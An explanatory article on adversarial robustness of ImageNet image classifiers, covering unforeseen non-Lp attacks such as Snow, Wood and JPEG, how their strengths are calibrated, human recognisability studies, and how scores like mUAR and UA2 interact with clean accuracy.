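# Does larger-scale pretraining make image classifiers more robust to unforeseen attacks than their clean accuracy predicts?

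## Unforeseen attacks, pretraining scale and clean accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled pictures by adjusting the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers mostly match the labels. The usual test is ImageNet-1K, a dataset of 1,000 classes such as "black swan" and "espresso maker". It has about 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images with withheld labels, according to *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). Most published scores refer to the validation images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images for which the classifier's first choice of label is correct. An older, more lenient measure accepts the right label anywhere among the top five.

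Clean accuracy rose considerably once researchers began pretraining networks on datasets far larger than ImageNet-1K. Many of these large models also make fewer errors than small ones when someone deliberately alters the test images, even in ways the models were not prepared for. Because the two improvements tend to occur together, it is hard to tell whether the larger datasets improve robustness directly or whether more accurate classifiers are simply harder to push into an error.

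### Adversarial examples and attacks

Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that make a neural network err. Two research groups independently showed how to compute such changes in 2013, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) includes an example in which each pixel's red, green and blue values differ from the original by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person still recognises the picture, but a standard network mislabels it with high confidence.

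A usable definition also needs a limit on what the attacker may do. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) presented the first version of ImageNet-UA, the main suite of unforeseen attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2023 with new attacks and a new score. The relevant definition comes from the rewrite, which gives each image a set of permitted altered versions. If the classifier labels the original image correctly, an adversarial example is any image in that set that it labels wrongly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attacker has searched the set for an error.

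In most research, a limit on the distance between the original and altered pixel values defines the set of allowed changes. Attacks within such a limit are called Lp attacks, where p specifies how distance is measured. An L∞ attack limits the largest change to any single value, for instance to 4/255 of the full range. An L2 attack limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels heavily if the rest stay nearly untouched. The limit is called the distortion size, written ε.

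Non-Lp attacks limit something other than the Lp norm of the pixel changes. In the Elastic attack of the ImageNet-UA suite, the attacker warps the picture by shifting pixels along a smooth field of small displacements. In the Snow attack, the attacker adds snowflakes and tunes the brightness of each one. A single flake may change the pixels beneath it by far more than 4/255, yet the picture still plainly shows a swan. The attacker searches over displacements or flake brightness instead of raw pixel values, and ε limits those quantities, so its units differ from attack to attack.

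Real attackers have little reason to stay within an Lp limit. NIST describes how researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing websites had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers who perturb the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The maker of an ad blocker cannot train it on perturbations that advertisers have yet to devise. Kang and colleagues call an attack unforeseen if the designer of the defence does not know it and if it leaves the true label unchanged to human eyes. The second condition rules out changes such as painting over the object in an image, which would not expose a weakness in the classifier.

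The result also depends on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has access to the whole system, including its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs. One black-box method is to create adversarial examples on a substitute network in the hope that they also fool the target. Both versions of ImageNet-UA use white-box attacks, which are closer to the worst case.

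The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual choice. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label. For an L∞ attack the steps are these:

1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
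2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to make the answer worse.
3. Move every value a small fixed amount in that direction.
4. If any value has left the permitted range, set it back to the nearest permitted value (the projection), and return to the second step.

PGD updates the image at each step by xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))], where L is the loss, θ the network's parameters, y the correct label, α the step size and Π the projection. Non-Lp attacks can use the same search, but adjust displacements or snowflakes instead of pixels. PGD can miss errors that exist, so accuracy under PGD can overestimate accuracy under a perfect search.

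Mądry and colleagues showed how much these choices matter by testing a single network under several attacks. The network classified images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. Clean accuracy was 87.3%. White-box PGD reduced it to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. When they ran the seven-step attack on an independently trained copy and used the resulting images on the original network, accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had been trained only on ordinary images.

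That network came from adversarial training, the standard defence. During training, engineers attack each batch of images with PGD and then adjust the parameters so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues express this as choosing the parameters θ to minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all permitted changes δ. The attacker's search is the inner maximisation, and training is the outer minimisation.

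Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a widely used mid-sized network. With ordinary training, it had a clean accuracy of 76.1% and an accuracy of zero under an L∞ attack at 4/255. With adversarial training at 8/255, it reached 38.9% under the same attack, but its clean accuracy was only 54.5%. The protection also does not reliably extend to other attacks. OpenAI warned that hardening a network against one kind of distortion can make it weaker against another, so testing with only one kind gives "a false sense of security".

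Most large pretrained classifiers have had no adversarial training, so every attack is unforeseen for them, including Lp attacks. Any robustness they have is a by-product of training for something else.

### Kinds of pretraining

The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) groups pretraining methods by whether the training signal comes from human-assigned labels, text that accompanies the image, or the image alone.

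For supervised pretraining, which uses labels, the small dataset is ImageNet-1K and the large one is ImageNet-21k, which some papers call ImageNet-22K. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) counts 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21k, so a network pretrained on the full collection has normally already seen the ImageNet-1K images. The labels in ImageNet-21k are less consistent, with one picture of a cow labelled "cow" and another "animal". Some classes hold fewer than ten images, and Ridnik and colleagues dropped every class with under 500, which left about 12.4 million images in 11,221 classes. Two models "pretrained on ImageNet-21k" may therefore have been trained on different data.

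Weakly supervised pretraining replaces careful labels with ones people have already attached to their pictures, such as hashtags. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) trained networks at Facebook to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photos. These labels are noisy because some tags, such as #repost, don't describe the picture, and users leave out most of what a photo contains (*Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, 2022). Even so, one network design pretrained on about 940 million photos reached 84.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, 4.6 points more than the same design trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The hashtags in that run were chosen to match the ImageNet classes, and a broader vocabulary of 17,000 hashtags gave lower accuracy on this test, so some of the gain came from the match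 between the two sets of labels.

Self-supervised pretraining needs neither labels nor text. The main example is DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023). Two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", process different crops of the same picture, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. The student also learns to match the teacher's output for patches of the picture that are blanked out in its own input. Oquab and colleagues curated the training set of 142 million images by starting from 1.2 billion web images and keeping those that resembled pictures in several existing datasets, including ImageNet-22k and the ImageNet-1K training set. The pretraining data was therefore tilted towards ImageNet by design, although DINOv2 used no ImageNet labels in pretraining.

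Image-text pretraining uses images paired with text, such as captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million of these pairs from the internet to train CLIP, which they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training makes the lists for an image and its own text more similar and the lists for mismatched images and texts less similar. OpenCLIP, a later open-source counterpart, includes models trained on about 2 billion pairs.

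More data usually means higher clean accuracy. Mahajan and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time they multiplied the number of photos by a given factor, until it neared its ceiling. But the number of images is a crude measure of scale. Oquab and colleagues pretrained one large architecture on three datasets for the same number of steps. Pretraining on ImageNet-22k, which has 14 million images, gave 85.9% accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Their curated set, ten times as large, gave 85.8%, and 142 million uncurated web images gave 83.3%.

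### From pretrained network to ImageNet classifier

Researchers commonly turn a pretrained network into a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes in one of three ways. Zero-shot classification needs no ImageNet training images. With CLIP, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a black swan", and the classifier picks the class whose sentence best matches the image. This requires a text network, so DINOv2 cannot do it on its own. A linear head is a single final layer trained on ImageNet-1K to turn the frozen pretrained network's output (its features) into class scores. Full fine-tuning continues training all the network's parameters on ImageNet-1K.

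| Pretrained model | Zero-shot | Linear head | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtag model (Mahajan and colleagues) | – | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Best CLIP model (Radford and colleagues) | 76.2% | 85.4% | – |
| Largest DINOv2 model (Oquab and colleagues) | – | 86.5% | 88.5% |

CLIP's clean accuracy varies by 9.2 points with no change to the pretrained image network. CLIP therefore has no single clean accuracy, and comparing a model that has a linear head with one that is fully fine-tuned can mislead. Robustness may also change. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven other collections of natural, unattacked images and found that the linear head slightly lowered average accuracy on them, although it raised accuracy on ImageNet.

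### What would count as a separate gain

In a hypothetical comparison, Model A, pretrained on ImageNet-1K, has 80% clean accuracy and 12% accuracy under a set of unforeseen attacks. Model B, pretrained on a billion images, has 86% and 20%. Model B is eight points more robust, but that gap alone doesn't show whether it is more robust than its higher clean accuracy predicts.

But Model B is also the better classifier, and some of the eight points may come from that alone. An image that a model mislabels before the attack normally counts as an error under attack too, so a model with fewer ordinary errors starts with an advantage. Isolating the effect of pretraining requires knowing what accuracy under attack to expect from a model with 86% clean accuracy and no unusual pretraining. If such models typically reach 20%, Model B's gain is what its clean accuracy predicts, and the billion images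 added nothing further. If they typically reach 14%, Model B exceeds the prediction by six points. If they reach 25%, it falls short by five, although it still beats Model A. Researchers predict this accuracy from a curve fitted to many baseline models, and the difference between the actual and predicted accuracy is the effective robustness.

Accuracy under attack does not rise in proportion to clean accuracy, so dividing the first by the second, which gives 15% for Model A and about 23% for Model B, is not a reliable way to compare them. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports figures for eight ImageNet models, seven of them self-supervised. The supervised model had the highest clean accuracy, 76.1%, which fell to 35.3% under a mild PGD attack. Barlow Twins, a self-supervised model, started lower, at 71.2%, but fell only to 42.4%. DINO,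 the forerunner of DINOv2, fell from 75.3% to 25.7%. Under a harsher PGD setting, all eight fell to 1.5% or less. With this much variation between models, comparing one pair cannot show whether larger-scale pretraining adds robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

The answer affects how developers should protect systems against attacks that do not exist yet. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that PGD attacks with distortion sizes of 16/255 or less still degrade the answers that open models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, give to questions about images. If the gains from large-scale pretraining only follow clean accuracy, scale brings no separate protection against new attacks, and any other way of reaching the same clean accuracy should work as well. Clean accuracy also has limited room to improve, since the best ImageNet-1K result that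 Oquab and colleagues could cite in 2023 was already 91.1%, less than nine points from the maximum. If the gains exceed the prediction, something about the large models adds resistance, and it becomes worth finding out whether that is the data, the network size or the training method. If the gains fall short, a developer who picks the large model for its higher raw score gets less protection than its clean accuracy predicts.

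## Choosing the attacks and fixing their strength

The comparison of Model A with Model B took each model's accuracy under attack as given, but that number depends on which attacks the tester runs and how far each one may alter the image (ε). The tester should fix both before evaluating any pretrained model, because a different ε can widen or erase an eight-point gap.

The attacks need to differ from one another, because two similar attacks mostly measure the same thing. OpenAI found that the widely used L∞ and L2 attacks give very similar information about a model, and recommended distortions unlike those used in training. The 2019 suite scored models on six attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. For the 2023 rewrite, Kaufmann and colleagues assembled nineteen non-Lp attacks, eighteen of them new. They picked eight as the core set because these were varied and worked on both small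 and large models. Developers may use the other eleven, which include Fog, to tune a defence, so that the core attacks remain unforeseen.

### How a non-Lp attack works

All nineteen attacks share one design. A function A takes the original image x and a set of adjustable numbers δ, the latent variables, and returns the attacked image:

x_adv = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here p is 2 or ∞, depending on the attack. There is still an Lp limit, but it applies to the latent variables rather than the pixels. A must be differentiable, meaning that the attacker can calculate how a small change in each latent variable would change the picture.

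The Wood attack overlays the picture with a pattern of rings, a little like wood grain. The rings come from concentric sine waves, F(u, v) = sin(√(u² + v²)), where u and v are coordinates measured from the centre of the pattern. Changing the latent variables, which are inputs to these waves, moves the light and dark bands. At the rewrite's medium strength, ε is 0.05.

The attacker searches with PGD, as for an Lp attack, but backpropagates the loss gradient through the pixels and then through A to the latent variables. In each round, the attacker overlays the current rings on the image, runs the classifier, and uses the chain rule to compute ∇_δ L = (∂A/∂δ)ᵀ ∇ₓL, with the pixel gradient taken at the attacked image. Wood uses 80 rounds with a step size of 0.005, and the projection keeps every latent variable between −0.05 and 0.05.

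The random start has little effect on the results. Over five different starts, the average score of an ordinary ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The attacks are much weaker without the gradient. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced it with a randomised search that tried 1,000 settings per image, average accuracy under attack was 74.1%, compared with 7.2% with the gradient.

The table describes the eight core attacks. Its last two columns give the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 when the latent variables are random and when the attacker has optimised them at medium strength.

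| Attack | Change to the picture | What the attacker adjusts | Random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Errors introduced in the compressed file, then converted back to pixels | The compressed values | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Elastic | Smooth warping | The displacement of each pixel | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| Wood | Overlaid rings | The inputs to the sine waves | 55.7% | 6.3% |
| Glitch | Greyed image cut into horizontal bars, with colour channels out of line | The colour shifts within each bar | 55.8% | 0.4% |
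| Kaleidoscope | Randomly coloured polygons on top | Fill colour and the brightness of border pixels | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Pixel | Blocks blurred into single colours | The degree of pixelation in each block | 74.1% | 0.3% |
| Snow | Added snowflakes | The intensity of each flake | 74.8% | 0.1% |
| Gabor | Patches of Gabor noise, a wave-like texture | The sparse points from which the texture grows | 47.7% | 0.9% |

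The random figures come from a sample of 1,000 test images, on which this network had a clean accuracy of 75.2%. The optimised figures come from the main evaluation, where its clean accuracy was 76.1%.

ε turns out to control only part of an attack's strength. Random snow costs the network less than half a point, and almost all the damage comes from the search. Random polygons take it down to 6.3% before any search begins, and a smaller ε would leave the polygons where they are. Newer designs cope far better with the same random polygons: ViT-small, a small vision transformer, kept 47.7%, and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, a small modern convolutional network, kept 60.7%. A high score on Kaleidoscope is therefore partly a sign that a model tolerates clutter, and only partly a sign that it resists an attacker.

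### The 2019 procedure: matching sizes by difficulty

Kang and colleagues used adversarial training to compare the strength of different attacks, because inspection can't show whether snowflakes of size 15 are a bigger change than pixel shifts of 4/255. If a network trained against an attack still does badly under it at some size, that size is hard. They define ATA(A, ε) as the best accuracy that any of their adversarially trained networks reached under attack A at size ε. They measured it with ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100, a subset made of every tenth ImageNet class.

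The calibration then has four steps:

1. Find the smallest size worth testing, ε_min. This is the largest ε at which an adversarially trained network still scores within 3 points of 87%, roughly what an ordinary network scores on these classes with no attack at all.
2. Find the largest size, ε_max. This is the smallest ε that either pushes the adversarially trained network below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
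3. List the candidates by doubling from ε_min to ε_max, and measure ATA at each one.
4. Keep the six candidates whose ATA values lie closest to those of the L∞ attack at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 (out of 255).

For Gabor, ε_min was 6.25 and ε_max was 3,200. Doubling gives ten candidates: 6.25, 12.5, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200. These are the six that survived, next to the L∞ sizes they stand in for:

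| L∞ size | ATA for L∞ | Gabor size | ATA for Gabor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 6.25 | 84.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 12.5 | 79.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 76.2 | 25 | 79.8 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 66.9 | 400 | 66.2 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 40.1 | 800 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 32 | 12.9 | 1,600 | 14.6 | 1.7 |

The differences average a little over two points. The L∞ size doubles between the third and fourth rows while the Gabor size grows sixteenfold, which suggests that the raw sizes mean little on their own.

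Other attacks matched less well. The procedure makes mild attacks about equally hard but ranks severe ones only loosely. Kang and colleagues published calibrations for ten attacks, whose ATA values at the smallest size all fall between 84.0 and 85.9. At the largest size the values range from 1.1 for the L∞ version of JPEG to 64.7 for Fog. Fog's last three sizes, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, are almost equally hard (68.4, 67.9 and 64.7), and the strongest is about as difficult as an L∞ attack of size 8.

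Calibration also takes a lot of compute because each candidate size requires adversarial training. Later users can avoid repeating it by using the published sizes and reference accuracies. A script in the released code calibrates a new attack against the L∞ values. The thresholds depend on the dataset. For CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues stopped at 40% instead of 25%, because a random guess is right more often with ten classes.

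### The 2023 procedure: low, medium and high

Kaufmann and colleagues simplified this to one low, one medium and one high size per attack, and report their main results at medium. A model now needs eight attack runs for its headline score, where six attacks at six sizes had needed thirty-six. Some of the settings, with a plain L∞ attack for comparison:

| Attack | Low | Medium | High | Norm on δ | Search steps |
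|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain L∞ | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | L∞ | 50 |
| JPEG | 1/255 | 3/255 | 6/255 | L∞ | 80 |
| Wood | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | L∞ | 80 |
| Snow | 10 | 15 | 25 | L2 | 100 |
| Gabor | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | L∞ | 100 |

The two versions of ImageNet-UA share attack names but use different units for attack size. For the Gabor attack, sizes go up to 1,600 in the 2019 version and 0.06 in the 2023 version, so a size, or a result tied to a size, can't be carried over from one version to the other.

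Attacks labelled "medium" can differ in difficulty. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L2 attacks kept 39.7% accuracy under medium JPEG and 0.3% under medium Kaleidoscope. To set the strengths, Kaufmann and colleagues asked people whether they could still recognise the pictures, rather than matching the attacks to a reference.

### Can people still recognise the pictures?

Paid raters viewed images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet (100 classes according to the recruitment notes). For each image, they had to choose the right label from a list or mark the image as too corrupted. Four raters judged each image, and the majority decided the result.

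| Images | Correct | Marked corrupted or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| All attacks, average | 91.2% | 4.5% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% |

Seven of the eight attacks lower human accuracy by 2 to 5.5 points. (The plain mean of the eight rows is 90.8%, slightly under the published 91.2%.) Glitch lowers it more, and most of the extra failures are images that raters declared unreadable. It is therefore doubtful that Glitch preserves the label for about one image in six, and preserving the label is one of the two conditions for an unforeseen attack in the 2019 paper. This barely affects comparisons between models for now, because the best Glitch score in the main results of Kaufmann and colleagues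 was 23.8%, far below human accuracy.

The raters had an easier task than the classifiers because they were told that one of the offered labels was correct and asked to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary. The 91.2% figure therefore probably somewhat overestimates how many attacked images still show their label.

How much an attack distorts an image also depends on the network it targets. OpenAI ran one strong attack on three networks and found that the distortion was more visible when the network was better defended. Against a weak network, the attack can succeed long before it reaches the maximum distortion allowed. Testers who check only images made to fool a weak network can therefore approve a limit that would produce unreadable images against a strong one, so they should check images from attacks on the most robust model they have.

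Even an established Lp limit can fail such a check. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best adversarially trained network after an L∞ attack at 8/255. From a small study, they estimated that people would score only about 90% on the attacked test set, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fit their original label. A perfect score is out of reach at that attack strength, and a model that came close would be matching labels that people reject.

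Some researchers set a stricter limit and require that people not notice the attack at all. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a trial in which people spotted most L∞ attacks at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255, but did poorly on smaller ones. ImageNet-UA follows a looser standard. Under the stricter one, even its medium L∞ size would be too large, and Snow and Wood would be excluded. The stricter limit makes sense where people review the images and would catch a suspicious one. Ad blockers and upload filters have no such reviewer, and their attackers only need the picture to remain usable.

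### Sizes that hide the answer

Human recognition sets an upper bound on ε, but we can't use it to find where below that bound the models differ. The gap between two models can depend heavily on ε. Suppose Model A's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% with no attack to zero at ε = 4, and Model B's falls from 86% to zero at ε = 5. At ε = 0.5 they score 70% and 77.4%, a gap of 7.4 points, which is close to the 6-point gap in their clean accuracies. The gap grows to 11.6 points at ε = 2 and 17.2 points at ε = 4, then disappears from ε = 5 onwards because both models score zero.

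Both extremes occur in the published data for the JPEG attack. Kaufmann and colleagues ran it on four networks, once with random changes and once with changes optimised against each network:

| Network | Clean | Random JPEG changes | Optimised JPEG changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 82.1% | 82.2% | 0% |
| ViT-small | 78.5% | 78.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 74.3% | 0% |
| Swin-small, adversarially trained | 71.1% | 71.6% | 42.0% |

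The random version is too weak to measure robustness. Every network stays within a percentage point of its clean accuracy, and the four rank in the same order as they do on clean images. Robustness would therefore appear to rise with clean accuracy, but only because the test is measuring clean accuracy again. The adversarially trained network comes last, even though it is the only one with real resistance to this attack.

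The optimised version has the opposite fault. It separates the defended network from the rest but puts all the ordinary ones at zero. Much larger models also score zero in the main results. ConvNeXt-V2-large, trained on ImageNet-22K as well as ImageNet-1K, scored 0.0% under medium JPEG. So did ConvNeXt-V2-huge and Swin-base, which used ImageNet-1K alone, and the old ResNet-50, which is nine to eleven points behind the other three in clean accuracy. These zeros could hide any benefit from the extra pretraining data. One model might withstand JPEG changes twice as large as another, but both would score zero if 3/255 is more than either can withstand. The large DINOv2 model scored 14.3%, though a stronger search might lower that figure.

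The 2019 suite also barely separates undefended networks (those without adversarial training), even though it averages over six attack sizes. On its JPEG attack, eight undefended networks, including one pretrained on about a billion photos, all scored 1.8 or 1.9. A score of 100 means as good as adversarial training against that attack. Kang and colleagues calibrated the sizes on defended networks, so most of them are too large for undefended ones.

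Some calibration rules are designed to make the attack strong enough to bring a standard network's accuracy close to zero. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) raises ε from zero until a standard network's accuracy first drops below 1%, then uses that ε for every model. The rule suits that paper, which compares variants of adversarial training, because any accuracy above that level must come from the defence. It is close to the worst choice for comparing pretrained models with no defence.

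### Reporting several sizes

A middle size, where the models are neither near their clean accuracy nor near zero, avoids both faults. On medium Elastic, for example, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 4.4%, Swin-base 31.4% and ConvNeXt-V2-huge 42.5%, so the differences between models are visible. But even a well-chosen size can mislead on its own, because models lose accuracy at different rates as the attack gets stronger, and their ranking may change.

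Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give a clear case. They took five CIFAR-10 networks that differed in how they had been trained, and attacked them at three L∞ sizes that are all common in the literature. Converted from error rates to accuracy, the results are:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
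| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with a margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the five methods at 1/255, third at 4/255, and better than only the standard network at 8/255. A paper that reported only one attack size could therefore recommend or dismiss the method using correct figures. Risse and colleagues counted twelve papers that gave results for only one size, out of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020.

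Model rankings still change with attack size in tests with larger networks and stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked ten adversarially trained ImageNet models under L∞ attacks at a range of sizes, and every model moved by at least two places. On CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks, 17 of 20 models moved by five or more. Reversals above the customary size were rarer, and on ImageNet only one pair of models swapped places under L∞ at a size above 4/255. Both papers show that a ranking at one attack size should be checked at others, but they deal with Lp attacks and mostly with defended networks, so they don't show how often large pretrained models change places under Snow or Wood.

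The fullest remedy is to plot accuracy against ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. Instead of running a separate attack at every size, a tester can save effort by searching for the smallest ε that causes an error on each image. Accuracy at any given ε is then the share of images for which this smallest value is higher. Scionis and colleagues build their curves this way and rank models by the area underneath, which removes the need to pick one size. They caution that the area doesn't show whether a model is strong against small changes or large ones. In this setting, the far end of the curve may also lie beyond the point where people can recognise the images, and accuracy there should not count towards a model's score.

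Benchmarks can also cover many attack strengths without drawing full curves for every image. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including warping and colour changes, at twenty strengths each. OpenAI had earlier warned that testing too narrow a range of strengths can reverse a conclusion, and advised using the widest range in which people still recognise the images.

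A sensible minimum for comparing pretrained models on the 2023 suite is to run the low, medium and high sizes and report accuracy for each attack separately, alongside clean accuracy. The average alone would not show that JPEG adds nothing to it for most of the models. If the baseline models all score zero on an attack even at the low size, the tester can keep halving ε until some score above zero, then add that size for every model. The tester should choose ε using only the baseline models, because someone who adjusts it while watching the large pretrained model's results can always find the size that makes that model look best.

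## Turning accuracies under attack into one score

Eight attacks at three sizes give 24 accuracies for every model, so researchers usually combine them into one score, using one of several formulas. To judge whether pretraining adds robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts, readers should check how clean accuracy affects each formula's score. If a model can score higher just by labelling more unaltered images correctly, a high score is not evidence of extra robustness.

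### UAR and mUAR, the 2019 scores

The 2019 suite measures each model against ATA(A, ε), the adversarial training accuracy that Kang and colleagues had already used to set the attack sizes. Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness, or UAR, is the model's total accuracy over the attack's six sizes as a percentage of the total ATA:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ), with k running from 1 to 6

The mUAR is the unweighted average of the UARs for the suite's six attacks. Developers may train against L∞ and L2 attacks because neither is among the six. On ImageNet-100, an ordinary ResNet-50 had an mUAR of 14.0, and adversarial training against L2 attacks raised it to as much as 50.7.

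Dividing by ATA makes scores under hard and easy attacks more comparable. The six ATA values add up to 449.6 for Fog and 356.2 for JPEG, so a point of accuracy under JPEG adds 26% more to the mUAR than a point under Fog. The division affects comparisons between models only through this weighting. Within one attack, all models share the same divisor, so their order and the ratios between their scores don't change.

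Clean accuracy therefore still affects the score, as an example with Gabor shows. Gabor's six ATA values add up to 369.1. Suppose two models have clean accuracies of 95% and 85%, and the smallest Gabor size causes no new errors in either, while the other five sizes reduce the accuracy of both to zero. Their UARs are 100 × 95 / 369.1 = 25.7 and 100 × 85 / 369.1 = 23.0. The models are equally resistant because every size has the same effect on both. The 2.7-point gap comes entirely from images that the less accurate model mislabelled before any attack.

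In practice, undefended networks lose most of their accuracy even at small attack sizes, which leaves less room for this effect. ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, had a Gabor UAR of 5.3, or about 20 points of accuracy in total over six sizes. Its mUAR was 13.4, and the same design pretrained on about a billion photos reached 19.0. Clean accuracy on the 100 test classes was 95.9% without the photos and 97.1% with them. If accuracy under attack had risen in proportion, the mUAR would have gone from 13.4 to 13.6, so the simple carry-over in the Gabor example explains little of the gain. But accuracy under attack may normally rise much faster than in proportion to clean accuracy, so this calculation can't settle whether the photos added any robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

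### A reference trained on fewer classes

The ATA values come from ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-100. With ordinary training, one reaches 86.7% clean accuracy. The large pretrained models were trained on at least the full ImageNet dataset, and Kang and colleagues scored them on the same 100 classes by ignoring their outputs for the other 900. Most of these models reach 94 to 97% on clean images. Even a ResNet-50 trained and scored this way reaches 94.2%, 7.5 points more than the one trained on ImageNet-100.

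This mismatch changes what a UAR of 100 means. At the smallest Gabor size, the reference accuracy is 84.0%. A model with 97% clean accuracy can lose 13 points and still match the reference, while one with 86.7% can lose only 2.7. Kang and colleagues recommend using the ResNet-50 values for every architecture so that scores stay comparable. That is sensible, but "as good as adversarial training" then means as good as a network adversarially trained on far fewer images.

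Higher clean accuracy does not guarantee a higher score, however. The ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-100 had an mUAR of 14.0, against 13.2 for the one trained on full ImageNet. Under the L∞ attack, their UARs were 7.3 and 2.7. The two networks learned different tasks, one with 100 possible answers and the other with 1,000, and correcting for clean accuracy won't remove that difference. Comparisons are safer among models that all learned all 1,000 classes.

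The clean accuracy used alongside a UAR should also come from the same 100-class test, because the gap between two models can depend on which classes are tested. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) reports that the two ResNeXt-101s score 79.3% and 82.2% on all 1,000 classes, a gap of 2.9 points. On the 100 classes, the gap is 1.2 points.

### UA2, the 2023 score

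Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the reference networks. Their score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight core attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) Σ Acc(A, ε_A), over the eight attacks A

Here ε_A is the attack's medium size unless the score is labeled "low" or "high". The large DINOv2 model has a UA2 of 27.7, which means it correctly labels 27.7% of the attacked test images, averaged over the eight attacks. UA2 is easier to interpret than UAR. It also doesn't require adversarial training to calibrate a new attack, and because the test covers full ImageNet, the matching clean accuracy is the one most papers report.

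UA2 does not adjust for the difficulty of each attack. An attack that produces widely varying results across models can decide the comparison, while one that reduces nearly every model to zero has almost no effect on it. DINOv2 scores 27.7 on UA2, compared with 25.8 for a ViT-base (a mid-sized vision transformer) with L∞ adversarial training. But under the Kaleidoscope attack, DINOv2 keeps 46.2% accuracy and the ViT-base 8.1%. Without that attack, the order reverses, with averages of 25.1 for DINOv2 and 28.3 for the ViT-base. Kaleidoscope's random polygons also do much of their damage before any search begins, which makes it an awkward attack to decide the ranking.

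The same happens with two models that differ in pretraining data. ConvNeXt-V2-large, pretrained on ImageNet-22K, has a UA2 of 19.2, and the bigger ConvNeXt-V2-huge, which used only ImageNet-1K, has 17.7. Without the Wood attack, their scores are 17.0 and 17.2.

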